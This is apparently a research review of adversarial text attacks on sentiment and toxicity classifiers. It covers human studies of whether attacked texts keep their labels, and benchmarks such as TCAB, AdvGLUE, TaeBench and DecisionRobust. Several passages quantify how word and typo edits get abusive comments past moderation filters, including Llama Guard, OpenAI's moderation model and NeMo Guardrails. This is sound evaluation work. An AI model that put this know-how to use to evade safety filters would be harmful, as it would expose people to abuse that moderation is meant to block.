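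Counting a median of exactly 3 as a changed label affects sentiment more than toxicity, because reviews often mix praise and criticism, while raters have little reason to choose the middle for a comment full of insults. Suppose 51% of the edited reviews keep their label, 20% have a median of exactly 3, and 29% get the opposite label. The study would report that 49% changed, although only 29% were reversed. Asthana and colleagues don't publish the real share of neutral medians.

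Climate tweets labelled neutral follow a different rule and keep their label only if the median rating is exactly 3. A median even slightly above or below 3 counts as a change.

Under this rule, if five workers picked numbers at random, the median would be above 3 about 32% of the time, below 3 another 32%, and exactly 3 about 37%. So a rate of about 50% for positive and negative reviews is well above chance.

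Typos rarely change how a reader judges a review's sentiment, so they can serve as a rough substitute for the missing control. When Pruthi and colleagues checked their own typo attack, nearly all the reviews kept their sentiment. In TCAB's study, the same attack, limited to one typo, preserved the label of only 61% of SST-2 texts and 50% of IMDB reviews. One typo can't plausibly reverse the sentiment of half the IMDB reviews, which average 231 words. Much of the label change the study reports must therefore come from the raters, the scoring rule or reviews that were already ambiguous.

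The raters may be part of the problem. *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluation?* (Chiang and Lee, 2023) avoided Mechanical Turk because, in an earlier study, workers there couldn't tell short stories by people from those by GPT-2, a 2019 language model, whereas English teachers clearly preferred the human ones. In a test run for *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021), many Mechanical Turk workers agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserves the meaning of a sentence.

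### Why toxic comments keep their label more often

The usual explanation for why attacked toxic comments keep their true label more often than attacked reviews is that one edit can reverse the sentiment of a short review but rarely removes every insult from a comment. In one of TCAB's Wikipedia comments, for example, a typo turned a slur into "regarded" but left several obscene insults in place.

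That explanation is only partly right. DeepWordBug, Pruthi and VIPER change letters and mostly leave the words recognizable, yet the texts they attacked kept their labels on average 55% of the time in the three sentiment datasets and 83% of the time in the three toxicity datasets. This 28-point gap is almost as large as the gap of about 30 points for all twelve attacks. Most of it would probably exist even without the edits.

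The effect of swapping words shows up more clearly when typos serve as the baseline.

| Attack | Type of edit | SST-2 texts that kept their label | Wikipedia comments that kept their label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pruthi | One typo | 61% | 78% |
| TextFooler | Similar words | 43% | 74% |
| BAE | Words predicted by BERT | 31% | 79% |

On the short reviews in SST-2, TextFooler scores 18 points below Pruthi, the typo attack, and BAE scores 30 points below it. On Wikipedia comments, the three attacks score about the same. Each figure is based on at most 90 texts, so it has a margin of error of about 10 points. The 30-point gap is too large to be chance, and it is consistent with the fact that BAE often replaces a word with its opposite.

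### A survey with unedited texts

For a larger survey, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy showed 378 people a mix of edited reviews and unedited controls from three sentiment datasets. The edits came from nine word-replacement attacks on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and no review was longer than 50 words. Participants had to label each review positive or negative, with no neutral option, and say whether it looked computer-altered. Later they compared other edited texts with the originals and rated from 1 to 4 how well the meaning had survived.

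The table shows the five attacks that are also in TCAB. Its last column gives the share of attacked SST-2 texts that kept their true label in TCAB's study.

| Attack | Labelled correctly | Meaning kept (1–4) | Judged computer-altered | TCAB, SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 55.4% | 1.70 | 50.6% | 31% |
| PSO | 63.5% | 1.99 | 68.5% | 52% |
| FasterGenetic | 84.2% | 2.67 | 46.5% | 48% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 2.47 | 61.5% | 43% |
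| IGA | 87.5% | 2.58 | 59.1% | 62% |
| All nine attacks | 71.9% | 2.11 | 60.3% | – |
| Unedited texts | 88.8% | – | 21.4% | – |

Participants disagreed with the official label for 11% of the unedited texts, so not every disagreement on an edited text was the attack's fault. A simple correction assumes that people misread edited texts just as often. If p is the share of edited texts that really kept their label, then

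71.9% = p × 88.8% + (1 − p) × 11.2%

which gives p ≈ 78%. By this estimate, the nine attacks changed the true label of about a fifth of the reviews.

The five attacks tested in both studies average 75% in this survey and 47% in TCAB's. The texts, victims and raters all differed, but the missing neutral option is a likely reason for much of the gap. A forced choice makes attacks look better at preserving labels than they are, because raters who can't tell will still pick the original label half the time. BAE's 55.4% is close to what guessing would produce. BAE ranks last and IGA first in both studies, and that agreement is stronger evidence than either study's exact percentages. IGA's "enthusiastic" was probably an unusually bad edit for that attack.

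An attack can also do well on one of the three tests and poorly on another. People labelled TextFooler's texts almost as accurately as unedited ones, but judged 61.5% of them computer-altered. They suspected BAE's texts less often, but those texts were much less likely to keep their label. Replacing "good" with "bad" leaves a natural sentence but reverses its sentiment, so judging attacks by how natural their texts look can favour those that change the label.

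Limiting the number of edits doesn't prevent attacks from changing a text's true label. Dyrmishi and colleagues found no correlation between the share of words changed and how often people chose the correct label, though texts with more changes looked more suspicious and less clear.

The 60.3% figure probably overstates how often people would notice an attack in ordinary reading, because participants were told in the questionnaire that a program might have replaced some words, and half of the texts in the first part were edited. Even so, they picked out only 45% of the changed words in texts they believed to be altered.

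### What happens when attacks must preserve meaning

Morris and colleagues tested whether attacked texts kept their meaning. They took 100 successful attacks from each of several experiments and showed ten Mechanical Turk workers the original and edited texts side by side. The workers rated whether the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's edits averaged 3.28 and the Genetic attack's averaged 2.70. Both averages were below 4 ("agree"), the minimum Morris and colleagues had proposed for an acceptable edit.

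The wording of such questions affects the answers. Earlier studies often asked whether the two texts were similar, and people tend to say yes when the texts share most of their words, even if the meaning has changed. This may be one reason attacks did well in the papers that introduced them.

Morris and colleagues then built TFAdjusted, a version of TextFooler with stricter rules. They asked people to rate edits at different levels of automatically measured similarity and looked for the level at which the average answer was "agree". Based on these ratings, they raised the minimum cosine similarity between a word and its substitute from 0.5 to 0.9 and required a similarity of 0.98 between the whole texts. They also added a grammar checker. The table shows the effect on attacks against BERT.

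| Dataset | Meaning rating, before | Meaning rating, after | Success rate, before | Success rate, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| IMDB | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |

One of the surviving attacks changed only "film" to "films" in "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd", and BERT's prediction switched from negative to positive. The review is still negative, so this is a real mistake by the classifier.

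The rule about similar words causes most of the drop. Removing it returns the success rate to 87.1% on IMDB and 52.9% on MR, while removing the grammar checker raises the rate by about one point at most.

The new limits reject every edit below a cutoff, including those that people would have accepted, so the low success rates don't show that BERT resists nine-tenths of acceptable edits. Hauser and colleagues make this objection and found a number of acceptable substitutions at lower similarity scores. The limits also require edits to preserve the text's meaning, though a sentiment label can stay correct when the meaning changes. Still, the original success rates of 85% to 93% clearly depended on edits that most readers wouldn't consider equivalent.

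Morris and colleagues also used both sets of rules when they compared TextFooler's search method with the genetic algorithm on the same MR sentences.

| Rules | Search method | Success rate | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's | Greedy, by word importance | 91.1% | 77 |
| TextFooler's | Genetic algorithm | 95.0% | 3,226 |
| TFAdjusted's | Greedy, by word importance | 10.6% | 27 |
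| TFAdjusted's | Genetic algorithm | 12.0% | 4,432 |

Changing the rules shifts the success rate by about 80 points, compared with one to four points for changing the search method. The genetic algorithm has a small advantage but uses over 40 times as many queries.

### The claim that 96% to 99% of attacks are invalid

Hauser and colleagues reached the most pessimistic conclusion about word replacement, that 96% to 99% of successful attacks don't preserve meaning. They studied TextFooler, PWWS, BERT-Attack and BAE on Yelp reviews and AG News, a dataset of news stories sorted by topic.

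Nobody rated whole attacked texts for this figure. Ten workers rated each of 100 word replacements per attack, shown inside a fragment of 11 words, on a scale from 1 to 7. A replacement was valid if it averaged at least 5, which stands for "somewhat agree". For TextFooler, about 24% met this standard, and for BAE about 3%. Hauser and colleagues then estimated how often every replacement in an attack would be valid:

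P(valid attack) ≈ Σᵢ p(i) × qⁱ

Here p(i) is the share of attacks that change i words, and q is the share of replacements that are valid. With q = 24%, an attack has a 24% chance of being valid if it changes one word, 5.8% if it changes two, and 1.4% if it changes three. The average over attacks of all sizes, weighted by p(i), is about 4% for TextFooler and 1% for BAE.

The formula treats the replacements in a text as independent. Hauser and colleagues admit that they aren't, but argue that the estimate of valid attacks is probably too high, partly because readers are less likely to accept several changes at once. The estimate could also be too low. Suppose half of all texts contain words with good synonyms, so that 48% of their replacements are valid, while no replacements are valid in the other half. The average is still 24%, but the share of valid three-word attacks becomes half of 0.48³,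 or 5.5%, four times the estimate.

Even if the figure is right, it is weak evidence about whether texts keep their label. A text counts as invalid if even one replacement is poor, including a change from "rotten" to "fresh" in a review that is still clearly negative. The figure can therefore be consistent with the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues, in which people labelled 85.9% of TextFooler's reviews correctly.

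TextFooler's similarity check compares each new version of a text with the previous one. Hauser and colleagues also tested the attack with a check against the original text, which cut its success rate from 90.5% to 49.2% on Yelp and from 85.0% to 25.0% on AG News.

### Why synonym attacks use so few synonyms

In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2022) examined 26,600 words that PWWS had replaced in news stories to find the cause of the bad replacements. PWWS takes its substitutes from WordNet, which lists separate synonyms for each sense of a word, but PWWS doesn't check which sense applies. In "I highly recommend it", the matching synonym is "commend", but PWWS may also use "urge", which belongs to a different sense of "recommend".

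Only 20.2% of the replacements were synonyms for the original word in the sense used in the text, while 75.4% were synonyms for a different sense of the word. Most of the rest were other forms of the same word, such as "recommends" for "recommend".

Other sources of substitutes contained even fewer synonyms. The 30 nearest words in the counter-fitted vectors that TextFooler uses included an average of 0.22 WordNet synonyms in the right sense, and BERT's top 30 predictions for a masked word included an average of 0.08.

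The constraints didn't make up for this:

- Similarity between word vectors could recognize opposites almost perfectly, but was not much better than chance at telling right-sense synonyms from wrong-sense ones.
- The sentence encoder gave nearly the same score whether a word had become its synonym or its opposite.
- When Chiang and Lee put an average of 4.37 wrong verb forms into each of 1,039 correct texts, the grammar checker reported only 0.97 errors per text.

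The last result weakens one of the claims for TFAdjusted. The checker finds no errors in its edits, but Chiang and Lee found that many of them are ungrammatical changes of word form, which the high similarity threshold favours.

Chiang and Lee's measure relies on WordNet and a program that predicts the sense of each word, rather than on human ratings of the texts. A replacement can keep the label the same without being a synonym, as when "pie" becomes "ham" in a restaurant review. Their results therefore explain why meaning changes so often, but don't show how often the label changes.

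### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Newer attacks on short reviews still do not reliably preserve the true label. Guo and colleagues, whose own attack scored 70.4% in human ratings on short movie reviews, also used GPT-4o as a judge. It labelled 91.5% of the original reviews correctly, but its score fell to between 61% and 66% on reviews edited by five label-only attacks limited to very few queries.

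A language model is a questionable judge of whether an attacked text keeps its label, because the same kind of attack can fool it. When GPT-4o gives an edited review a new label, either the sentiment has changed or GPT-4o has made the mistake the attack is meant to cause. The true share of preserved labels could therefore be higher than measured. In Chiang and Lee's 2023 experiments, language models ranked texts much as English teachers did, but the raters were scoring quality, such as grammar and fluency, which is a safer task than labeling for a model that the attack may fool.

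Results are very different for other tasks. In fact-checking, where changing a single name or verb can make a true statement false, an attack by Fazla and colleagues preserved the meaning of only 7% of its texts. They blame replacements that fit the sentence but don't mean the same as the original word, and suspect that deleting words caused most of the nonsensical texts.

Na, Choi and Lee (2025), in *Q-FAKER*, report that texts keep their true label much more often under an attack that keeps the first half of a text and has a language model rewrite the rest. In a task about sensitive information, four people correctly labelled 84% of the original texts and 82% of the attacked ones. In a spam task, they correctly labelled 97% and 94%. A spam message can probably undergo far more editing than a one-line review before its true label changes.

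Modified text can also remain believable. In *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks* (2025), 244 people read a summary of events and judged how realistic deceptive statements about them were. The original statements averaged 3.89, those modified to fool people averaged 3.83, and those modified to fool a classifier averaged 3.85, with no statistically significant differences. But the test measured plausibility, so a changed detail would pass if it fitted the summary.

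### Does abuse have to look natural?

Someone posting abuse needs the target to understand it, but the text can be ungrammatical, oddly spelled or obviously disguised. People have long written insults with symbols in place of letters. By this argument, studies that reject an attack because readers notice it set a requirement that the attacker doesn't have.

*Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2022) raises the objection in its title and calls for a rethink of how the field does research. Morris and colleagues had already accepted part of the objection when they wrote that their constraints wouldn't suit every attacker, and that some situations call for fewer or looser ones.

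Dyrmishi and colleagues take the opposite view for text that people will read. They argue that malicious text has to get past human judgment as well as a classifier, so an edit that looks unnatural is not a relevant threat. The argument is convincing for phishing emails and fake news, which work only if readers believe them, and for fake reviews, but it is much less convincing for insults. Dyrmishi and colleagues accept that the right criteria depend on the attacker's situation. Their own example of failed hate speech is a text that readers no longer perceive as hateful, which the other side also counts as a failure.

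An abuser has reason to make an edited comment look natural if a moderator reads every comment before it appears, or if the platform runs software that detects edited text, but not if a classifier alone decides what to publish.

When someone is trying to post abuse on an automatically moderated site, it matters little that people noticed 60.3% of altered texts, that TextFooler introduced new grammatical errors in half of its edits, or that few attacks preserve the exact meaning. Label preservation still matters, because an attack fails if it makes the comment no longer abusive. Multiplying TCAB's success rates by the share of attacked texts that kept their label gives a rough estimate of how often an attack both fooled the classifier and left the comment toxic.

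| Dataset | Attack | Success rate | Kept their label | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | TextFooler | 82% | 74% | 61% |
| Wikipedia | DeepWordBug | 79% | 84% | 66% |
| Hatebase | TextFooler | 83% | 82% | 68% |
| Hatebase | DeepWordBug | 76% | 87% | 66% |
| Civil Comments | TextFooler | 98% | 80% | 78% |
| Civil Comments | DeepWordBug | 99% | 84% | 83% |

The two attacks are too close to rank with so few rated texts, but all six estimates are above 60%. The estimates are probably a little low, because some unedited toxic comments would also have failed the raters' test.

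## Benchmarks that filter their attacks

Nearly all of the attacks stored in TCAB are unchecked. The benchmarks AdvGLUE, TaeBench and DecisionRobust use people, language models or both to discard edited texts that seem invalid, and then test other classifiers on the rest. This filtering removes many texts whose label has changed, and it also affects which classifiers do well on the benchmark.

### Stored attacks and fresh attacks

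*Robust Text Classification* (Sourati, Deshpande and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two ways of testing a classifier f. A researcher can run a fresh attack on f itself and measure its accuracy under attack. The researcher can also collect texts that fooled other models, give them to f unchanged, and measure the share of these texts x′ that f classifies correctly (f(x′) = y). Like TCAB's examples, the collected texts exploit the weak points of the models attacked earlier, so the second test measures how many of those weak points f shares.

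Generating new attacks for each classifier takes far more computing than using a fixed test set, which a new classifier only has to label once. *SHIELD* (2020) tested a defense on movie reviews, hate speech and clickbait, and generated new adversarial examples for every pair of attack and target model. With 14 attacks, three datasets and four types of network, this required 168 separate sets. A fifth type of network would add 42 more.

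A fixed test set also gives every classifier the same texts, unlike TCAB's original attacks. But benchmark designers must choose which texts to store, and most prefer those that fool several models. Sourati and colleagues attacked BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT until each attack had succeeded 800 times on each model, then kept only the texts on which the attack had fooled all three. This left 347 original texts for the BAE attack on a dataset of Wikipedia articles.

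### AdvGLUE

GLUE is a widely used collection of language tasks. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, built an adversarial version of five of them, known as AdvGLUE. One of the five is sentiment classification on SST-2. They filtered the output of word-replacement and typo attacks in three steps:

1. They attacked three proxy models (a BERT, a RoBERTa and an ensemble of RoBERTas) and kept an edited text only if it also fooled the other two.
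2. They discarded texts in which the attack had changed more than 15% of the words.
3. They showed the remaining texts to five trained crowdworkers each. A text stayed in if at least four workers agreed on its label and that label was the original one.

The 15% limit is strict for short texts: in a six-word sentence, it forbids changing even one word. When Jin and colleagues used TextFooler to attack BERT, the edits to short movie reviews exceeded this limit on average, so the rule alone probably removes many of TextFooler's successes.

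The table shows the effect of all three steps on SST-2. Both success rates are shares of the texts that the proxies classified correctly before the attack.

| Attack | Success rate before filtering | Success rate after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 95.4% | 9.0% |
| PSO | 89.1% | 8.3% |
| TextBugger | 88.1% | 8.9% |
| BERT-Attack | 39.8% | 4.0% |

Wang and colleagues write in their abstract that around 90% of the examples either change the meaning or mislead human annotators. According to the body of the paper, automatic steps removed 60% to 80% of the examples, for poor transfer or too many changed words, before any annotator saw them. Annotators disagreed too much on 30% to 40% of the remaining examples and gave 20% to 30% a new label. The 90% figure is therefore not the share that people rejected, as readers often assume.

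At the middle of each range, the automatic steps would remove 70 of 100 successful attacks and leave 30. The annotators would disagree about roughly 10 of those 30 and find a clear change of label in about 8, or about a quarter. That would leave 12 attacks.

Nobody knows how many of the other 70 were invalid. An edit that fools BERT but not RoBERTa can still be a valid attack on BERT. TextFooler's 9.0% is the share of texts for which it found an edit that fooled three models, changed few words and convinced at least four of five annotators. The figure is therefore much too low as an estimate of how often TextFooler fools a given classifier with a valid edit.

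The SST-2 part of AdvGLUE's test set contains 1,420 texts. About half come from typo and word-replacement attacks, and 15% come from attacks that rewrite the sentence. The other third either has distracting text added, such as a random web address, or comes from templates written by people. Wang and colleagues considered the texts in this third valid by design and did not apply the human filter to them. They keep the test set hidden, so developers must upload their models to get a score.

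| Classifier | Accuracy on AdvGLUE's SST-2 texts |
|---|---|
| BERT (large) | 33.0% |
| DeBERTa (large) | 57.9% |
| RoBERTa (large) | 58.5% |
| ELECTRA (large) | 58.6% |
| T5 (large) | 60.6% |
| ALBERT (XXL) | 66.8% |

BERT scored 33.0%, while guessing would give about 50% on a task with two labels. An attack can push a classifier below chance, but this BERT was not the one Wang and colleagues had attacked. They had retrained it from a different random starting point. It scored so low because the filter kept texts that fool models like it, and similar models share many of their mistakes.

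Similarity to the proxies doesn't fully explain the scores, though. RoBERTa was also a proxy, and its retrained copy scored 58.5%, level with ELECTRA, which was not a proxy. Changing the random starting point was apparently enough for RoBERTa to classify more than half of the texts correctly, so many of the stored attacks depend on the exact model they were made for. The four classifiers that scored between 57.9% and 60.6% are too close to rank, because a score on 1,420 texts has a margin of error of about 2.6 points.

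### How TaeBench selects toxic texts

In *TaeBench*, Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to toxicity, using classifiers for most of the filtering. They ran 25 attack recipes against three proxy models, two based on DistilBERT and one on a version of BERT adapted to abusive language. Twenty of the recipes are variants of ToxicTrap, an attack designed for toxicity classifiers, and these produced two thirds of the raw texts. The other five are DeepWordBug, TextBugger, A2T, PWWS and TextFooler.

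The toxic originals came from the Davidson tweets and from a dataset that Zhu and colleagues call Jigsaw. They say this dataset comes from Wikipedia's discussion pages, but its 1.48 million training comments are far too many for that source. One of their examples complains about who is running Seattle, so the data probably comes at least partly from Civil Comments.

That example also shows why the attacks need filtering. A recipe changed "incompetent idiots" to "capable geeks", and the proxy model correctly stopped classifying the comment as toxic. A better attack changed "imbecile" to "knucklehead".

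The table follows the texts through the filters. At each stage, people rated a random sample of about 200.

| After this step | Texts left | Rated toxic | Rated natural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attacks | 936,742 | 88.5% | 79.6% |
| Removing duplicates | 475,248 | 88.8% | 81.6% |
| Grammar checker | 425,048 | 88.7% | 80.9% |
| Classifier for natural text | 401,782 | 88.0% | 85.3% |
| Two classifiers for toxicity | 264,672 | 94.2% | 86.0% |

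TaeBench keeps 28% of the raw attacks. More than two thirds of the discarded texts were exact duplicates, which similar recipes produce in large numbers, so the discarded texts were not necessarily bad. The share of toxic texts rose from 88.5% to 94.2% after filtering, only slightly more than chance could produce between two samples of this size.

Only the last step clearly improved the labels, but most of the texts it discarded were probably valid. It kept a text only if a prompted language model (Mistral 7B) and a RoBERTa classifier trained on the project's own annotations both called it toxic. Mistral's accuracy was 76%. Based on the human ratings, about 48,000 of the 401,782 texts before this step were not toxic, compared with about 15,000 of the 264,672 after it. The filter removed roughly 33,000 non-toxic texts and 104,000 toxic ones, though these estimates are rough because the samples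 were small.

TaeBench's filter removes any toxic text that fools either of the two checking classifiers, so the benchmark loses some of its most effective attacks. AdvGLUE's transfer filter does the opposite, keeping the texts that fool the most proxies.

TaeBench's 94.2% also isn't directly comparable with the roughly 81% of attacked toxic texts that kept their label in TCAB, because Zhu and colleagues used in-house annotators and a broad definition of toxicity that includes requests for sexual advice.

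### Misses and false alarms

Zhu and colleagues then ran the stored texts through four toxicity filters. They also made a smaller collection of harmless comments, edited so that a proxy model classified them as toxic. These were harder to produce. Although most comments are harmless, the recipes produced 102,667 of them, about a ninth of the number of toxic ones. Only 4,193 passed the filters.

The table shows the results on the Jigsaw texts. Its first column of figures gives the share of unedited toxic comments that each filter missed.

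| Filter | Unedited toxic comments missed | Attacked toxic comments missed | Attacked harmless comments flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| detoxify (unbiased version) | 9.1% | 36.2% | 81.3% |
| OpenAI text-moderation-007 | 24.1% | 21.7% | 33.4% |
| Llama Guard 7B | 43.8% | 77.2% | 3.5% |
| NeMo Guardrails with GPT-3.5-turbo | Not reported | 8.9% | 60.3% |

All four versions are old. Detoxify dates from 2020 and Llama Guard 7B from 2023, and both OpenAI models have newer successors, so the table provides little information about the products these companies offer now.

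Counting only missed attacks favors filters that flag too much, since a filter that flags everything misses none. By that count, NeMo Guardrails looks by far the most robust and Llama Guard the least, but NeMo Guardrails also flagged 60.3% of the harmless texts, against 3.5% for Llama Guard. Averaging the two error rates puts OpenAI's model first at 27.5%, followed by NeMo Guardrails at 34.6%, Llama Guard at 40.4% and detoxify at 58.7%. The harmless texts had already fooled a proxy, so the last column overstates how often these filters would flag ordinary comments.

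Llama Guard missed 43.8% of unaltered toxic comments. Its makers may define harmful content differently from the people who labelled the dataset, in which case many of its misses have nothing to do with the attacks. Zhu and colleagues count a miss as a successful attack whether or not the filter had recognized the original comment.

They also write that the classifiers miss more attacked comments than unedited ones. That is true of detoxify and Llama Guard, but OpenAI's model missed slightly fewer attacked Jigsaw comments (21.7%) than unedited ones (24.1%). On the tweets, its misses rose from 24.9% to 36.4%.

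The two columns cover different comments, so the fall doesn't show that the edits helped OpenAI's model. The unedited set includes every toxic comment in the test data. The attacked set starts only from comments that a proxy model had recognized as toxic, and the final filtering step keeps only those that two more classifiers still recognize. Those comments are probably more obviously toxic than average, so the edits probably raised Llama Guard's miss rate by more than the 33-point difference between the columns. The paper doesn't give each model's miss rate on the unedited versions of the same comments, which is needed to measure the effect of the edits.

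### DecisionRobust and its decision models

In September 2026, TypeSafe AI introduced Jev, which it calls a decision model. Unlike a BERT classifier, which can only choose among the labels it was trained on, Jev receives its instructions and options along with the text. The same model can therefore sort reviews, screen spam or choose which tool a software agent should use. It returns a choice, a score or the probability that a statement is true, rather than a written answer. Other developers soon released similar models.

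In *DecisionRobust* (October 2026), Lan, Liu and colleagues tested how well decision models withstand edited inputs. For the text part, they attacked Jev with eight methods, including DeepWordBug, TextFooler and PSO, then saved the edited texts and gave them to five other decision models. The tasks include sentiment classification on 50 SST-2 texts and unsafe-content detection on 60 texts.

One text can have several edited versions, so Lan and colleagues define two success rates. Let D be the set of texts that the model classifies correctly before the attack, and let Kᵢ be the number of edited versions of text i. Let sᵢⱼ be 1 if version j of text i fools the model and 0 otherwise.

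Per text: ASR = Σᵢ maxⱼ sᵢⱼ / |D|

Per candidate: ASR = Σᵢ Σⱼ sᵢⱼ / Σᵢ Kᵢ

Suppose one text has eight edited versions, one of which fools the model, and another has two, neither of which does. The success rate is 1/2 (50%) per text and 1/10 (10%) per candidate. The per-text rate is a form of any-attack counting, so it rises as the benchmark adds attacks.

To check whether edits preserved the original labels, Lan and colleagues gave each edited text to GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash without telling them the original label. An edit passed only if both models gave that label. The checked rates count a text as broken only if an edit that passed fools the model under attack, and they use the same denominator as the unchecked rates.

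| Model | SST-2 texts broken | Broken by an edit that passed the check | Share of broken texts that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 93.9% | 73.5% | 78% |
| KEV | 70.2% | 34.0% | 48% |
| AutoTrust | 75.5% | 24.5% | 32% |
| OpenJEV | 64.6% | 16.7% | 26% |
| Bosun | 68.1% | 31.9% | 47% |
| Liquid D1 | 77.6% | 38.8% | 50% |

With fewer than 50 eligible texts per model, each rate could easily be off by more than ten points. There is still a clear difference between Jev, for which most of the broken texts pass the check, and the models that received Jev's stored attacks, for which half or more fail.

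Many of the edits that transfer between models may have changed the sentiment. A typo chosen to fool Jev may not fool another model, but an edit that turns a complaint into praise should change the answer of every good classifier. Selecting attacks for transfer can therefore favor edits that make the original label wrong. AdvGLUE chose texts that fooled three models before asking people about the labels, so its annotators may have seen more changed labels than a random sample of attacks would contain.

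On the unsafe-content task, the share of texts broken fell similarly, from 60.0% to 25.0% for Jev and from 54.4% to 19.3% for KEV, when Lan and colleagues required the edit to pass the filter.

### Transfer is much weaker than a fresh attack

The strongest attack in DecisionRobust is Charmer, which edits characters and runs a much longer search than DeepWordBug. The table shows how four attacks did against Jev on SST-2. Lan and colleagues asked for the sentiment in two formats and counted the results for each format separately. The query counts are averages over SST-2 and three other datasets.

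| Attack on Jev | Success rate | Success rate after label check | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | 22.4% | 18.4% | 115 |
| TextFooler | 30.6% | 12.2% | 329 |
| PSO | 64.3% | 13.3% | 2,027 |
| Charmer | 94.9% | 59.2% | 5,756 |

PSO succeeds almost three times as often as DeepWordBug before the check, but less often than DeepWordBug after it. PSO replaces words with others that have the same sememes, which can easily change the sentiment of a review, while most of DeepWordBug's typos don't.

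Charmer also provides the best measure of how much an attack weakens when its edits are tried on other models. Across all the tasks on which Lan and colleagues used it, and counting only edits that passed the label check, Charmer fooled Jev on 93.1% of texts. The same stored edits fooled the other five models on 12.9% to 28.2% of texts. DeepWordBug lost less, falling from 20.3% to between 5.2% and 11.9%. A long search finds edits that suit one model, and much of their advantage disappears on other models.

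Nobody ran Charmer directly against AutoTrust, so AutoTrust's 12.9% in the transfer results doesn't show that it is very robust to Charmer. A new search against AutoTrust with the same number of queries might do about as well as Charmer did on Jev.

### Do small edits move Jev at all?

*DecisionRobust* seems to contradict a benchmark from a few weeks earlier. In the September version of *JevAdvBench*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reported that rewording barely affects the same version of Jev. They made one fixed edit at a time to 812 questions and counted how often Jev's answer changed. Jev sometimes answers an identical request differently, so they also sent each request twice, and 1.0% of the answers changed. Spacing changes and synonyms together also changed 1.0%, and paraphrases changed 1.5%. Appending an outside observer's opinion, with no new facts, changed 12.1%.

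These edits were much milder than those of a typical attack. Of the 812 edits in the first group, 739 changed only the spacing. Hu and colleagues also reworded the question put to Jev rather than the text it was judging, whereas DecisionRobust's attacks edit that text. The biggest difference may be that the September edits were fixed in advance, while DeepWordBug, TextFooler and Charmer use Jev's scores to choose the next change.

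For comparison, Lan and colleagues had a language model paraphrase each text in DecisionRobust four times. The model could edit the same fields as the attacks but got no feedback from Jev. On SST-2, at least one of the four paraphrases fooled Jev for 2.0% of texts, or 1.0% after the label check. That is close to the 1.5% in JevAdvBench, even though the paraphrases in DecisionRobust changed the reviews themselves. Without feedback, rewording hardly affects Jev in either benchmark.

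Hu and colleagues revised JevAdvBench in October and added a search. A language model proposes up to 24 edits per round, receives the change each one caused in Jev's output, and then proposes more. For typos, a greedy search replaces the language model. With this search, among edits that passed a review of the labels, character edits succeeded 24.1% of the time, word edits 9.1% and sentence edits 8.0%. Successful searches for character edits took a median of 578 queries.

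JevAdvBench excludes edits that fail its review from the denominator, which raises its attack success rates relative to DecisionRobust's. Counting those edits as failed attacks gives rates of roughly 18% for character edits and 6% for word edits. In DecisionRobust, DeepWordBug, which edits characters, and TextFooler, which replaces words, reached 18.4% and 12.2% on SST-2 after the label check. With this adjustment the two benchmarks no longer disagree much, though the close match for character edits is partly luck because the tasks differ.

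The revised benchmark also compares a single proposed edit with the full search, and success rose from 13.1% to 43.2%. Those figures include misleading arguments and injected commands, which are far more effective than typos, so they don't measure the effect of searching on classic edits alone. Together with the paraphrase comparison, they make adaptive search the most likely explanation for most of the difference. The rest of the gap to DecisionRobust's 73.5% comes mainly from Charmer's very long searches and from counting a text as broken if any of eight attacks succeeds.

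### Language models as label checkers

The checked rates depend on the accuracy of the models that do the checking. Attacks can fool GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, just as they could fool GPT-4o when Guo and colleagues used it as a judge. This is another possible explanation for the large drop among transferred attacks in DecisionRobust. An edit that fools Jev, KEV and AutoTrust without changing the sentiment may well fool GPT-5 mini too, and the benchmark then discards a valid attack. People would have to label the discarded texts to find out how often this happened, because the published rates can't show it.

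Hu and colleagues give their reviewing models more information. The reviewer sees the original text, the correct answer and the exact edit, so the edit is less likely to fool it. In the revised version, a model from a different company must also confirm most rejections. Word edits succeeded 27.5% of the time before the review, three times the rate after it.

But the reviewers often disagree. Claude Opus 5.5 labelled 52 of the edited questions separately, and the first reviewer agreed with it on 75.0%. The chance-corrected agreement score was only 0.14, which implies that random labelling at the same rates would have produced about 71% agreement. A review with stricter instructions scored 0.41, but this may be too high because Hu and colleagues had used Claude's labels to adjust those instructions. With only about 50 questions, both scores are imprecise.

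Lan and colleagues had people judge every text edit for their final test set. They first chose edits that fooled as many of the six models as possible while covering a range of tasks, and ended up with 141 of 10,093. They then tested 30 models, 24 of which were not used in the selection.

| Model | Part of the selection? | Accuracy on clean texts | Accuracy on the 141 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | Yes, and attacked directly | 97.9% | 27.0% |
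| KEV (9 billion parameters) | Yes | 86.5% | 51.1% |
| KEV-27B | No | 92.9% | 69.5% |
| OpenAI Decisions | No | 91.4% | 77.9% |

Human review makes the labels of these 141 edits more trustworthy than those of the larger pool, but the ranking is still unfair. Every attack was built to fool Jev, which, as expected, has the lowest accuracy on the edits despite having the highest clean accuracy in the table. KEV-27B may lead the smaller KEV because it is larger, because it wasn't used to select the edits, or both. If the benchmark instead stored the results of attacks on OpenAI's service, that service could rank last.

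## Using collected attacks to detect attacks and train classifiers

Stored attacks rank classifiers unfairly, but they can serve as training data. A platform could use them to train a separate program to spot edited texts, which is the purpose of TCAB, or to retrain its toxicity classifier on attacked comments with the correct labels. An attacker who notices either change can adapt to it, and few published experiments test what happens then.

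### How TCAB's detector works

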